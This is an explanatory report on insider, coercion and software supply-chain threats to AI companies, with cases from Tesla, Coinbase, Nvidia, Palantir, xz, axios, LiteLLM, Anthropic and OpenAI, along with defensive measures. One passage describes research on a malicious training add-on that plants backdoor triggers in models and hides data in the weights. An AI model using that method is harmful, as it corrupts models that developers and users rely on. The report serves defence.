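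Reporting the bribe offer worked at Tesla, and reporting becomes more useful as a briber approaches more people. If each person has a 10% chance of reporting the offer, independently of the others, a briber who approaches 20 people has an 88% chance of being reported at least once. The Coinbase criminals recruited a group, so they may have taken this risk repeatedly. A vendor's agent might not know whom to tell at the client, and might not trust a supervisor who could be taking bribes too. A direct line to the client's security team would avoid both problems.

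Coinbase offered its $20 million reward after the theft, for information leading to arrests and convictions. A company that wants early warnings needs to reward people for reporting a bribe offer, even if nobody is convicted. The reward can be smaller than the bribe, because someone who reports also keeps their job and stays out of prison. People who have already accepted a small payment are harder to persuade, since reporting the briber means admitting what they did. A promise of leniency might persuade them to report, but it would also make the first payment seem safer to accept. The company could limit the promise to people who report before they have handed anything over.

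Limiting staff access worked best in these two cases. The Coinbase agents could not sell passwords or private keys because they never had access to them. Coinbase could also have let agents open a customer's record only while that customer had an active request, and capped how many records each agent could view in a day. A bribed agent could still have sold the records of customers who called, but gathering tens of thousands would have taken longer or required more people. At Tesla, allowing only approved software to run on company computers might have stopped the malware even if the employee had agreed to install it.

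An AI developer can apply the same limits to its own staff and contractors. It can show raters only the examples assigned to them and give some of the same examples to several people, so that one person's strange answers stand out. The Korea Daily reports that Anthropic requires several employees to authorize access to its core datasets, so a briber has to win over more than one person. These limits also slow down honest work. A support agent who can't see a customer's earlier transactions may be unable to solve the customer's problem, and managers facing a growing queue of complaints will be tempted to widen access again.

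## Coercion and seduction: the Nvidia and Palantir cases of 2026

Coercion differs from bribery in that an employee who refuses may lose something they already have, such as a relative's safety, a secret or the right to stay in the country. Seduction usually takes longer and sometimes supplies material for a later threat. Two American cases drew attention to these methods in late 2026. US officials suspected that a woman who had a relationship with Jensen Huang, chief executive of the AI chipmaker Nvidia, was working for Chinese intelligence. US prosecutors also charged a Russian man with following employees of a company that journalists identified as Palantir, which makes data analysis software for armies and government agencies.

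### Why a threat works differently from a bribe

The Tesla employee could report Kriuchkov and go back to work. Someone under threat may expect a report to set off the harm they fear, so a reward for reporting will tempt them less. Higher pay is little help either, because it can't free a detained parent. Coercion also saves the coercer money, since one threat can support many demands. But a coerced person usually wants the arrangement to end, while a bribed employee may look forward to the next payment, so an employer who can offer a way out has a better chance of winning back a coerced insider.

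A government can put pressure on an employee through relatives who live under its control. It can call in the parents for questioning, block a brother's promotion or refuse a sister a passport. The first message may be mild, such as a phone call from home mentioning that officials had asked about the employee's job. A background check might find nothing, because the employee need not have done anything wrong. Neither the employer nor the US police can protect relatives in another country.

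Blackmail works only while the target would rather obey than have a secret exposed. The secret may be an affair, an old offence, or the small favours that Nevo described. A recruiter can also bribe a target by paying off their debt, then threaten them by demanding the money back. Other threats are stronger against a worker whose visa depends on their employer. Such a worker has more to lose by confessing, because dismissal can also force them to leave the country.

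Many AI researchers come from abroad, and they can face these pressures without having done anything to invite them. If a company treats all foreign researchers as suspects, those who are threatened will be less willing to report it.

### The suspicions about Jensen Huang's relationship

By late October 2026, journalists were reporting that Huang was an intelligence target. On 30 October, China dismissed one such report as "groundless speculation", according to The New Indian Express' *China denies spying on Nvidia's Jensen Huang* (2026). AsiaOne's *China dismisses a spy plot claim involving Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that in early November Huang acknowledged to Nvidia's board that he had been intimate with a business executive. She had worked for Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips. On 9 November, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson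 Guo Jiakun called the spying allegation "nothing but a smear against China", according to Xinhua's *China rejects spy allegation linked to Nvidia CEO* (2026).

Some accounts of the US suspicions go further than others. Ma cites reports that officials believe China's Ministry of State Security recruited the woman, and that surveillance showed her passing information to Beijing. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), officials say she had contact with a Chinese spy agency. Contact alone would not make her an agent, and outsiders cannot examine the intelligence behind either account.

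Huang resigned on 12 November, the day after The New York Times published an account of a second affair, with one of his direct subordinates at Nvidia. The Associated Press said in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026) that it could not independently verify the accounts of either affair. PBS News' *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO* (2026) reports that the finance chief, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive. The board appointed a committee of independent directors, with its own lawyers, to investigate.

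Nvidia's chair then said the board "does not intend" to bring Huang back (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). President Trump publicly called for Huang's return on 22 November, and the board voted unanimously to reinstate him the next day, within days of the chair's statement. Nvidia said the board had received advice from senior US officials and was confident that his reinstatement "poses no national security risk". Trump added that the attorney general had confirmed the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*).

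The board's finding concerns the risk of having Huang back. It does not settle whether the woman was an agent or what she learned, and the committee's investigation continues. Ma reported in mid-November that the board did not think the relationship had compromised national security or company secrets, but the investigation had only just begun. The officials who advised the board may have had good grounds for their advice, but they were not neutral, because they served a president who wanted Huang back. Huang later disclosed that Trump had called him twice during his absence and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure the board (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

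House lawmakers questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December, and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, for nine hours the next day. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Teter's testimony "absolutely" contradicted Huang's. Mast also believed Teter had not known about the affair. The Democratic congressman Gregory Meeks said Teter had testified that the woman asked Huang for a job in government relations at Nvidia (Paoletto, 2026, *Nvidia lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang*). The request may have been innocent, but a foreign agent in that job would have been an insider in contact with US officials.

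On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he did not believe the woman was a Chinese asset. He said the US government had never given him a defensive briefing about her (a warning that a foreign service might be targeting him). PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he apologised for falling short of Nvidia's standards. If US intelligence was worried and nobody warned Huang, he lost a chance to end the relationship or report it.

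Huang also admitted that smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips into China, which he had long denied. He said he had learned in 2024 of a US investigation into whether Megaspeed was diverting chips there. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Smugglers can operate without seducing an executive, so his admission is not evidence that the relationship influenced Nvidia's sales. In her opening statement, included in Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that Huang's sales to China mattered more than his affairs.

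### Palantir staff followed and watched at home

*Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia* (Justice Department, 2026) announces charges against Igor D'iu, including acting as an unregistered foreign agent and interstate stalking. It does not name the company whose employees he allegedly spied on. Martin (2026) identifies it as Palantir, whose software Ukraine uses in its war with Russia, in *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow*.

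Prosecutors allege that D'iu's handlers recruited him over Telegram and that he crossed into the US illegally from Mexico in the summer of 2026. After he arrived, the handlers told him to buy laptops, phones and other equipment, according to Miller in *Russian Accused of Surveilling US Tech Company Over Its Support of Ukraine*. He allegedly photographed employees' laptop screens at cafés near the company's Palo Alto office and carried Wi-Fi equipment that his handlers could control remotely to collect data from staff nearby. Prosecutors have not said whether the equipment collected any data.

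The handlers also sent D'iu profiles of employees, including one executive. The profiles listed relatives, careers, home addresses and "strengths and weaknesses". D'iu allegedly posed as a food delivery driver and knocked on doors to check who lived there. Investigators found that all four addresses in the handlers' messages belonged to employees.

The police became involved after D'iu allegedly followed a female employee of the company for nearly 30 miles from the office. She made illegal turns and ran a red light to escape him, called 911 and found a patrol car near San Francisco. D'iu told police that he had wanted to ask her on a date. He then changed cars and left California on his handlers' orders, but returned several weeks later. Investigators say he later told them that his handlers had said the work was for "the Motherland" and that the company was a target because it was helping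 Ukraine. The FBI arrested him in October, and the charges have yet to be tested in court.

Handlers can watch an employee's home to prepare to pressure them. A visit to the door confirms the address and shows who else lives there. Repeated visits reveal when the employee is alone and which school the children attend. A list of weaknesses helps the handlers choose between money, a romantic approach and fear. A stranger can then make an implicit threat by mentioning the children's school. It is an inference that the surveillance in the Palantir case served this purpose, because the published allegations describe surveillance and intimidation but no demand for secrets. The handlers may have wanted only to frighten staff or to break into their devices.

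The operation seems to have been cheap. D'iu received three payments of $15,000, less than a twentieth of what Kriuchkov promised the Tesla employee. The FBI told Martin that Russian intelligence increasingly uses criminals and other "disposable agents", whom it can lose without losing a trained officer. Such people may also be careless. Palantir's cameras had recorded D'iu's rented car outside the office on the days before the pursuit, and may have recorded two attempts to follow other employees. The investigation began only after the woman asked for help.

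### Evidence from AI developers

As of early December 2026, no AI developer appears to have publicly confirmed that anyone coerced one of its employees. Victims have strong reasons to stay silent, so coercion cases are probably harder to count than bribes. D'iu's handlers were reportedly interested in Palantir because of Ukraine, and prosecutors have not accused him of trying to steal an AI model.

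Gladstone AI, a US consultancy, warned in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) that the Chinese government could put pressure on Chinese nationals working at American AI labs. The report relied heavily on unnamed interviewees, who may know of incidents that never reached a court. Readers cannot check their accounts or tell how many of them had first-hand knowledge, so the warning is a good reason to investigate but weak evidence of how often coercion happens.

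Anthropic's securities filing is stronger evidence of false applicants than of coercion. Constantin reports that the company told investors that people using false identities had already sought jobs there, but that it described pressure on existing staff only as a possibility. Investors can sue a company that misleads them, which gives some reason to believe the statement about applicants. The risk of lawsuits also encourages companies to list anything that might go wrong, so the warning about pressure is much less informative.

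### Reporting rules, training and safe disclosure

Many companies require staff to declare a relationship with someone at a customer or supplier because it could bias a business decision. At Nvidia, such a rule would have covered a relationship with someone at Megaspeed, even if nobody suspected espionage. Staff may also find it easier to obey, since declaring a relationship doesn't imply that their partner has done anything wrong. A rule that covered every new partner would intrude on private life and give the security team too many reports of harmless relationships. Both rules depend on employees telling the truth.

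If employees report their travel, a company can lend them a laptop with no sensitive files, suspend their access while they are away and ask afterwards whether anyone approached them. This would help someone who visits family in a country where officials might question them. But a coercer can tell the employee what to leave out, and Google's travel rules did not reveal that Ding was in Beijing while his badge was in California.

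OpenAI trains staff to recognise seduction, according to The Korea Daily, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. The company's briefings use old cases in which Russian intelligence sent women with champagne to American diplomats' hotel rooms, then tried other women and men. O'Neill, the former FBI operative, lists further warning signs, including requests to meet influential colleagues and encouragement to keep secrets. Many honest relationships show some of these signs too. Training can help employees notice an approach early, but once someone has threatened their family, it is of little use beyond having taught them whom to call.

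That call has to be safe to make. If disclosing an affair or a debt leads to dismissal, the employer is carrying out the blackmailer's threat. A company could promise not to dismiss anyone over the secret itself, and let staff speak to a small security team outside their chain of command. It could move the person to less sensitive work on full pay while it investigates, provide an immigration lawyer and help them contact the FBI. It could also treat people who were threatened more leniently than people who were bribed, because a promise of leniency gives nobody a reason to seek out a threat.

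The offer has limits, because a company cannot promise that prosecutors will ignore a crime, and it cannot protect a family abroad. Losing access to a major project could also damage a researcher's career even if their salary continues. Some bribed employees will claim they were threatened. Investigators would have to check those claims without treating every frightened employee as a liar, or the next person will not come forward.

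### Counterintelligence staff and executives who will not listen

AI companies are hiring more counterintelligence staff, who look for attempts by foreign services to recruit or watch a company's people. Ma cites figures from the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, compiled by Reuters, showing that Anthropic hired nine such staff in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 by mid-November. OpenAI hired nine in 2025 and 22 in 2026, while Nvidia hired 16 in 2026. Most of the salaries range from $200,000 to $500,000, so the three companies' 71 hires in 2026 would cost roughly $14 million to $36 million a year. The figures cover only new hires and don't show each company's total counterintelligence staff or how well they work.

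The companies have also recruited senior people from government. OpenAI made Aristedes Mahairas, an FBI veteran, its head of corporate security in August 2025. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA. Constantin, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic has hired from US intelligence for "internal risk" jobs that involve monitoring staff. Employees may be reluctant to confide in the people who monitor them, which is another reason to keep the team that receives disclosures separate.

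Security staff have the least power over the executives who employ them. O'Neill warns that by the time they raise a concern, the executive may be too emotionally involved to listen. He advises companies to give others a way to intervene, which in practice means a route to the board that the chief executive can't block. Access rules should cover senior people too. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit the building where its Superintelligence Lab works.

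Nvidia's board has created a committee of independent directors to oversee national security risks and export controls. The board is also looking for a chief compliance officer, who will report to a board committee. An employee worried about the chief executive could then tell someone who doesn't work for him. The directors would still have to act on the warning, and they took only 11 days to reverse Huang's departure.

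## Deceived employers and suppliers: false applicants, open-source maintainers and contractors

AI developers depend on many people they hardly know. A company may hire a remote engineer nobody there has met, install software that a volunteer maintains, and give a contractor's staff accounts on its systems. North Korean workers have used false identities to get remote jobs at hundreds of US companies. In 2026 attackers put malware into two widely used software packages, and a group of outsiders gained access to a restricted Anthropic model through a vendor.

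### Remote jobs under borrowed names

North Korea sends skilled programmers abroad, mainly to China and Russia, to earn foreign currency in remote jobs. A United Nations panel estimated in 2024 that they bring in between $250 million and $600 million a year. US sanctions forbid American companies to employ them, so they apply under the names of real Americans. Brokers supply stolen names, Social Security numbers and documents, and some Americans rent out their own identities.

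The worker also needs an American address. An accomplice in the US receives the employer's laptop, plugs it in at home and installs software that lets the worker control it from abroad, so the employer sees a company laptop on an ordinary American internet connection. Investigators call a house full of these machines a laptop farm.

False applicants use AI tools to write CVs, alter photographs and suggest answers during interviews. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers had used its model Claude to win technical jobs and do the work, and that some seemed unable to write code or hold a professional conversation in English without it. A manager who judges staff only by the code they deliver may not notice the deception.

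Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm from her home in Arizona for about three years. According to the US Justice Department, someone approached her in 2020 and asked her to be the American face of a company. She labelled each laptop with the associated employer and identity, and received some of the workers' wages. She also posted 49 laptops and other devices abroad, some to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. The workers used 68 stolen identities and got jobs at 309 US companies, among them a car maker, an aerospace manufacturer and a Silicon Valley technology company. FBI agents found more than 90 laptops when they searched her home in October 2023. She pleaded guilty, and in July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

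The scheme brought in more than $17 million, or about $55,000 per company. That looks more like wages than money from selling secrets, but a worker who only wants a salary still has an employee's access. In a separate case in 2025, prosecutors said someone overseas had used a laptop farm to open export-controlled files at a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

Anthropic told investors that it expected further false applicants, in a statement Constantin quotes. It gave no number, named no country and did not say whether it had hired any. North Korean workers are an obvious possibility, but a competitor or another state could use the same method.

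### Hiring checks that catch a false applicant

KnowBe4, a US company that trains office staff to recognise online deception, hired one of these workers in 2024 as a software engineer for its internal AI team. It had interviewed him four times by video and confirmed that his face matched the photograph on his application, which was a stock image he had altered with AI. The background check found no problem because he had stolen the identity of someone with a clean record.

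On 15 July, soon after the worker received his company laptop, security software detected him loading malware onto it. He told the security team he was trying to fix a slow router, then said he could not take a call. The team cut the laptop off about 25 minutes after the first alert. KnowBe4, which gives new employees little access, said he reached none of its data.

A background check establishes that the named person exists and has no criminal record, but not that the applicant is that person. An employer can check this most directly by meeting the new hire in person, comparing their face with an original identity document and handing over the laptop at the meeting. This is inconvenient for honest remote staff, but an AI developer could limit it to jobs that involve code, training data or weights. A notary or a partner's office could do the check for new hires who live far away.

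Other checks can help reveal a laptop farm. The company has reason to ask questions if an applicant wants the laptop sent to an address that isn't on their documents, or gives a bank account in another name. It can also block remote-control programs on its laptops, although the farm's operator can get around this by plugging a small device into the screen and keyboard ports. Recruiters should also find referees' contact details themselves, since an applicant can supply a false address, as Ding allegedly did with MiraclePlus.

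Interviewers can ask unexpected follow-up questions about an applicant's past work, or about the town where they claim to have studied. These questions are less effective now that applicants can get answers from AI within seconds. None of these checks would catch a planted insider like Kim Philby, who used his own name.

### The xz backdoor

A model developer's code relies on hundreds of open-source packages, many of which have one or two maintainers. An outsider who controls one of these packages can run code on every machine that installs its next version, which lets them do much of what an employee could.

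The best-known attempt, which took more than two years, began in 2021 when a programmer using the name Jia Tan started contributing useful changes to xz, a data compression tool found on most Linux computers. Its maintainer, Lasse Collin, worked on it unpaid. In 2022 several accounts with little other history complained that he was too slow and pressed him to bring in help. He gave Jia Tan more and more responsibility, including the right to publish releases. Nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan, but many researchers think the same people were behind that name and the accounts that complained.

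In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version of xz with a hidden backdoor. On some Linux systems it would have let whoever held a secret key run commands through the standard remote login service. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long and traced the delay to xz. He published his findings on 29 March, about five weeks after the release. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux distributions, but hardly any of the stable versions that companies run on their servers.

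Like a planted employee, Jia Tan did real work for years to earn his access, so checking that he had logged in properly would have found nothing wrong.

### The false meeting that compromised axios

Axios is a JavaScript library that programs use to request data over the web. Techzine reports that it is downloaded more than 300 million times a week. In March 2026, attackers spent about two weeks deceiving its lead maintainer, Jason Saayman. Saayman's account appears in a post by Solar Designer (2026), *Axios Supply-Chain Attack*, on a security mailing list.

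The attackers posed as the founder of a real company, copying his likeness and the company's branding. They invited Saayman to a workspace on Slack, the office messaging service, with plausible posts in its channels and what he later took to be fake profiles of employees and other open-source maintainers. Then they scheduled a Microsoft Teams meeting, which several people seemed to attend. During the meeting he saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. He assumed it was related to Teams and installed the update, which gave the attackers remote control of his computer and access to his account on npm, the public index of JavaScript packages.

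At 00:21 UTC on 31 March, the attackers published a version of axios that pulled in a malicious package, an earlier version of which they had put on npm 18 hours before. They released a second poisoned version of axios at about 01:00. By then, outsiders had noticed and were posting warnings on the project's page, which the attackers deleted using Saayman's account. Another contributor, who lacked Saayman's permissions, told the community about the deletions and contacted npm. npm removed both versions at 03:15, just under three hours after the first appeared.

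Techzine reports that researchers attributed the attack to UNC1069, a North Korean group that usually steals cryptocurrency. Saayman said the approach matched one that Google had already described in an article about the group's use of AI and social engineering against cryptocurrency companies. He might have recognised the trick if he had known about the article, but a volunteer maintainer has no security department to brief him.

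### Stolen credentials at LiteLLM in March

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program call more than 100 language models through one interface. Machines that run it often hold paid keys to several AI services, which makes them attractive targets for theft. Attackers compromised the package twice in 2026, and neither attack seems to have begun with anyone deceiving a maintainer.

The March attack began at Trivy, a free security scanner that LiteLLM ran on its own code. Trend Micro traces it to late February, when an attacker exploited a badly configured workflow to steal the access token of an automated Trivy account. Aqua Security, which makes Trivy, disclosed the theft on 1 March and began replacing its credentials. It did not replace them all at once, and the attackers may have seen some of the new ones. On 19 March the hacking group TeamPCP used credentials that still worked to redirect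 76 of the 77 version labels on one Trivy component to malicious code. Projects that requested an old version then received the attackers' code, and a scanner can usually read a project's secrets.

Five days later, someone uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the attacker seems to have bypassed the project's release process and published directly, probably from a maintainer's account. The malware collected cloud credentials, database passwords and other keys and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

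The malware was discovered because of a mistake in its code. One version ran every time Python started and then started Python again, so copies multiplied until a user's computer ran out of memory. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, that user traced the fault to the new package and published his findings. Without the mistake, the malware might have gone undetected for much longer.

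PyPI quarantined the packages after about 40 minutes. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) reports that it had deleted them by 16:00 UTC, more than five hours after the first upload. Researchers disagree on how much the attackers took. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* gives one figure in its headline but notes that estimates vary considerably. It also reports that a Google investigation found an installation window of more than six hours. Copies in companies' own caches might explain part of the gap between that window and the 40 minutes before quarantine. Even 40 minutes is long enough for thousands of automated build systems to fetch the latest version of a popular package.

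### The unrevoked key in October

LiteLLM rebuilt its release system after March, but an attacker used the new system to publish malware on 21 October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), by the project's head of security and an engineer, explains how the attack worked.

On 27 May someone at the company had accidentally published a file containing the master key to an experimental system for running AI agents. Staff noticed quickly, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but never cancelled the master key. On 10 October an attacker used it to enter the agent system. The agents needed permission to propose changes to LiteLLM's code on GitHub. The company had given them a token that belonged to the owner of its entire GitHub organization, rather than their own account with limited permissions.

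The attacker now controlled all of LiteLLM's code and used the build system to extract more secrets, including two engineers' tokens. The attacker then tried to make the release system fetch LiteLLM from a malicious copy. That change needed someone else's approval, which the attacker could not get, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the approval rule.

The remaining control was release approval. Normally an engineer starts a release and a special account, usable only from a physical device in LiteLLM's office, approves it. That same week, the company had relaxed the rule to speed up releases, so that any two engineers could start and approve one. The attacker started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with another's. Two-party authorization is supposed to require two people, but the system checked only for two accounts. Jensen and Wang point out that the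 attacker could have used the owner's token to remove even the stricter rule. They think the attacker used the engineers' tokens instead to leave fewer suspicious entries in the logs.

The release went out at 11:40 UTC, before dawn in California. Staff learned of it shortly before 13:00, and PyPI froze it by 13:23. The copies in LiteLLM's own container registry stayed up for almost another hour while colleagues woke the people who had access. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites the cloud security company Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads. Many were probably repeat downloads by automated systems, so the number of victims could be much smaller.

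Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon cloud credentials could access. Wiz said this matched a known fraud in which criminals run AI services at a victim's expense. No organization had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October. Australian police have charged two men over the earlier campaign and allege that they belong to TeamPCP.

### What a poisoned package could do to a training run

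The LiteLLM malware stole credentials, and the poisoned axios releases installed a remote-control program on the victim's computer. Criminals can profit from either, whatever the victim's job. Machine learning packages have also carried malware. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes how an attacker in 2022 put a false package on PyPI under the name of a component used by test versions of PyTorch, a standard library for training models. The installer gave PyPI's copy priority over the genuine one. In May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of the AI developer Mistral's Python package and more than 170 others, according to LiteLLM (2026).

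A package that runs during training could also change the model. Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *(A)iSpy*, built an add-on for ONNX Runtime, a program that trains and runs models. The add-on monitored the calculations during training and, when it detected a marked training example, strengthened that example's effect. A single poisoned image was enough to make image classifiers misread a chosen visual trigger more than 97% of the time. The add-on, which five malware scanners did not flag, could also hide the training settings in the finished model's weights, where an accomplice could read them after the model's release.

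The researchers used their own systems, and the image attack needs an accomplice to supply the marked example. A large language model is a much bigger target than an image classifier, and no public evidence suggests that anyone has done this to one. But the experiment shows that signing a package is only a partial defence, because a signature confirms who published the code without showing what it will do to a model in training. LiteLLM's October release carried the project's genuine signature because the project's own release system had built and signed it.

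### The vendor's account and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but released it only to selected partners, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private online forum had been using it since the day of the announcement. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Bloomberg's source supplied screenshots and a live demonstration, and said the group had not used the model for cybersecurity.

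One member of the group worked for a contractor to Anthropic and had access through that job. Fortune (2026), also citing Bloomberg, reports that the group guessed where the model was from information about Anthropic's past practices. Hackers had earlier taken that information from Mercor, a start-up that AI companies use to help train their models. Even without a password, the leak could be useful because outsiders could learn from it how Anthropic tended to arrange things, and someone with a contractor's login could then test their guesses.

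Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". According to The Next Web, Anthropic had found no evidence that the access affected its core systems or went beyond the vendor's environment. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, says Anthropic reported revoking the access, which supports the claim that outsiders got in. The details of how they got in come from Bloomberg's unnamed source and documents Bloomberg saw.

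The group could send the model requests but, as far as anyone has reported, could not copy its weights, so they could no longer use it once Anthropic closed the access. By Bloomberg's account, the contractor's employee shared access with friends, or at least with fellow enthusiasts. The employee does not seem to have been bribed or fooled, and a background check for criminal or foreign ties would probably have missed the risk.

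### Pinned versions and a waiting period

A company that pins its dependencies lists the exact version of each package it uses, and installs a new version only when someone changes the list. In March, LiteLLM's official container image was safe because it used pinned versions, while anyone who installed the latest version of LiteLLM during the attack got the malware. The list also has to include the packages that other packages install, since some victims got LiteLLM only as part of a tool for building AI agents.

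A version number is only a label, and attackers can move it to different code, as they did at Trivy. A safer list gives each file's cryptographic hash, a long number calculated from its contents. If anyone changes the file, the hash no longer matches, and the installation stops.

Pinning delays a malicious version but does not help if an engineer updates the list while that version is available. A company can add a rule that no new version enters its systems until it has been public for a set time, such as a week. A week's wait would have avoided the poisoned releases of axios and LiteLLM, which were all gone within hours, but not xz, which went undetected for about five weeks. The wait also delays urgent security fixes, so someone has to be able to make exceptions, and attackers may try to make a malicious release look urgent. Waiting works only because other people install new versions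 sooner and discover the problem.

### Isolated builds

Build systems automatically download and run outside code, often on machines that hold the keys for publishing the company's own software. In an isolated build, a temporary machine with no valuable keys downloads the packages and runs the tests, and a separate machine that runs no outside tools publishes the result. An attacker who compromised a scanner on the first machine would find little to steal. After March, LiteLLM adopted similar principles, limiting what each package can reach and keeping fewer secrets in its pipeline.

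A company can go further and block its training machines from the internet, letting them connect only to an internal store of approved packages. Malware that finds a password on one of these machines cannot send it out. Researchers will dislike waiting to try new libraries, so the company needs people to approve packages quickly, or staff will find ways around the block. Isolation also did not protect LiteLLM in October, because the attacker had an owner's control over the pipeline itself.

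### Logins and keys

A phishing-resistant login uses a hardware security key or a passkey stored on a device. The device responds only to the genuine website's address, so a false login page receives nothing it can reuse. This is a strong defence against the common attack in which a message asks an employee to log in. It would have done less in these cases. Saayman's attackers controlled his computer, where he could already have been logged in. LiteLLM's attacker stole tokens that GitHub had issued after the owner logged in, and Jia Tan used his own account.

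It would help more to require the physical key again for each dangerous action, such as publishing a release or switching off an approval rule. The attacker would then have to trick the key's owner into touching it at the right moment. Removing an approval rule should also require a second person's approval, even for the organization's owner.

Keys should also expire. If LiteLLM's master key had been set to last 90 days, it would have expired by late August, before the attacker used it in October. An expiring key stops working even if an employee forgets to cancel it. Expiry also causes failures when a legitimate program's key runs out overnight, so companies usually have software replace keys automatically.

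### Vendor access that ends

Contractors' accounts tend to stay open after their work ends, because the AI developer may not learn that someone at the vendor has changed jobs. The developer can give each contractor a personal account that closes on a set date unless a named employee renews it, and require the vendor to report departures within a day. It can also limit each account to particular models and to the vendor's managed computers, which makes a shared login harder to use.

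Expiring access alone would not have kept the forum group away from Mythos, since their member was working for the contractor at the time. The server would have had to refuse any account without permission for that model, even if its user knew the right address. If Bloomberg's report is right, Anthropic or its vendor was relying partly on outsiders not knowing the address. Comparing a log of Mythos users with the list of approved testers each day might have exposed the group within a day or two, but they had access for about two weeks before a reporter asked about it.

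## A hidden recorder at OpenAI

The outsiders who reached Mythos needed a contractor's login, but someone can hide a microphone in a meeting room without a login and without using the company's network. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. US prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, then an engineer at the company, of putting it there. He has pleaded not guilty, the law presumes him innocent, and his trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027.

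### From the first questions to the arrest

Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, had lived in the US for 15 years and studied at MIT and the University of California, Berkeley. He joined OpenAI in July 2025 and worked on its product team. According to Gioino's *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (2026), which draws on an FBI agent's affidavit, only executives and their assistants could reserve the conference room. They used it for leadership meetings and for briefings with government officials and business partners.

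The affidavit alleges that in about mid-August, Alfozan asked an AI assistant for OpenAI staff which meeting rooms held six or more people and where the company usually met outside partners. Between 24 and 30 September, someone used a chatbot account linked to his wife to develop an audio recorder. The user asked for continuous recording, live listening and encryption, then for a second and a third unit. Investigators connect the account to Alfozan partly because it shared identifiers and internet addresses with his own. The complaint does not charge his wife.

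The conference room had no camera at the time. Cameras elsewhere in the offices showed Alfozan near the room on ten days in September, including from 2:18 to 6:30 p.m. on the 28th, the day someone compiled the recorder's software. OpenAI believes the recorder was installed on or about that day, but the footage does not show Alfozan installing it.

Two days later, staff found the recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of the television, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI called it sophisticated and said it had used its own models to work out what the device was and where it came from. The hardware was a thumb-sized commercial circuit board with a microphone and a memory card, so any sophistication was probably in the software.

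OpenAI reported the recorder to the FBI, and by 5 October the room had a camera. That afternoon, the camera filmed Alfozan checking behind the television. A caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* describes the footage as showing him planting the recorder, but staff had found it five days earlier.

The same day, Alfozan left a bag in a printer room. Security staff searched it, found his wallet, his identity card and a second recording board of the same make, and removed the board. He collected the bag from lost property the next day and sent the company a list of items he said someone had stolen, including a credit card, about $500 in cash and a power bank. The list Gioino quotes does not include the board.

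The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him. By waiting nine days, OpenAI and the FBI obtained footage of a named person looking in the hiding place, which the September cameras had not provided, but a suspect remained an employee in the meantime. Google instead questioned Ding within a week of its alert, and he made a false statement and later downloaded the files. An employer that waits can first quietly remove the suspect's access to the most sensitive systems, though losing several permissions at once may alert the suspect. OpenAI could not have waited much longer, because Alfozan had a ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October.

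### The charge, the Saudi contacts and the bond

Alfozan is charged with one count under the federal Wiretap Act of using or trying to use a device to intercept spoken communications. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. Because the charge covers an attempt, prosecutors do not have to prove that the recorder captured a conversation. They have not charged him with espionage or stealing trade secrets, but when the arrest was announced, the director of national intelligence and the head of the FBI both described the case as a matter of national security.

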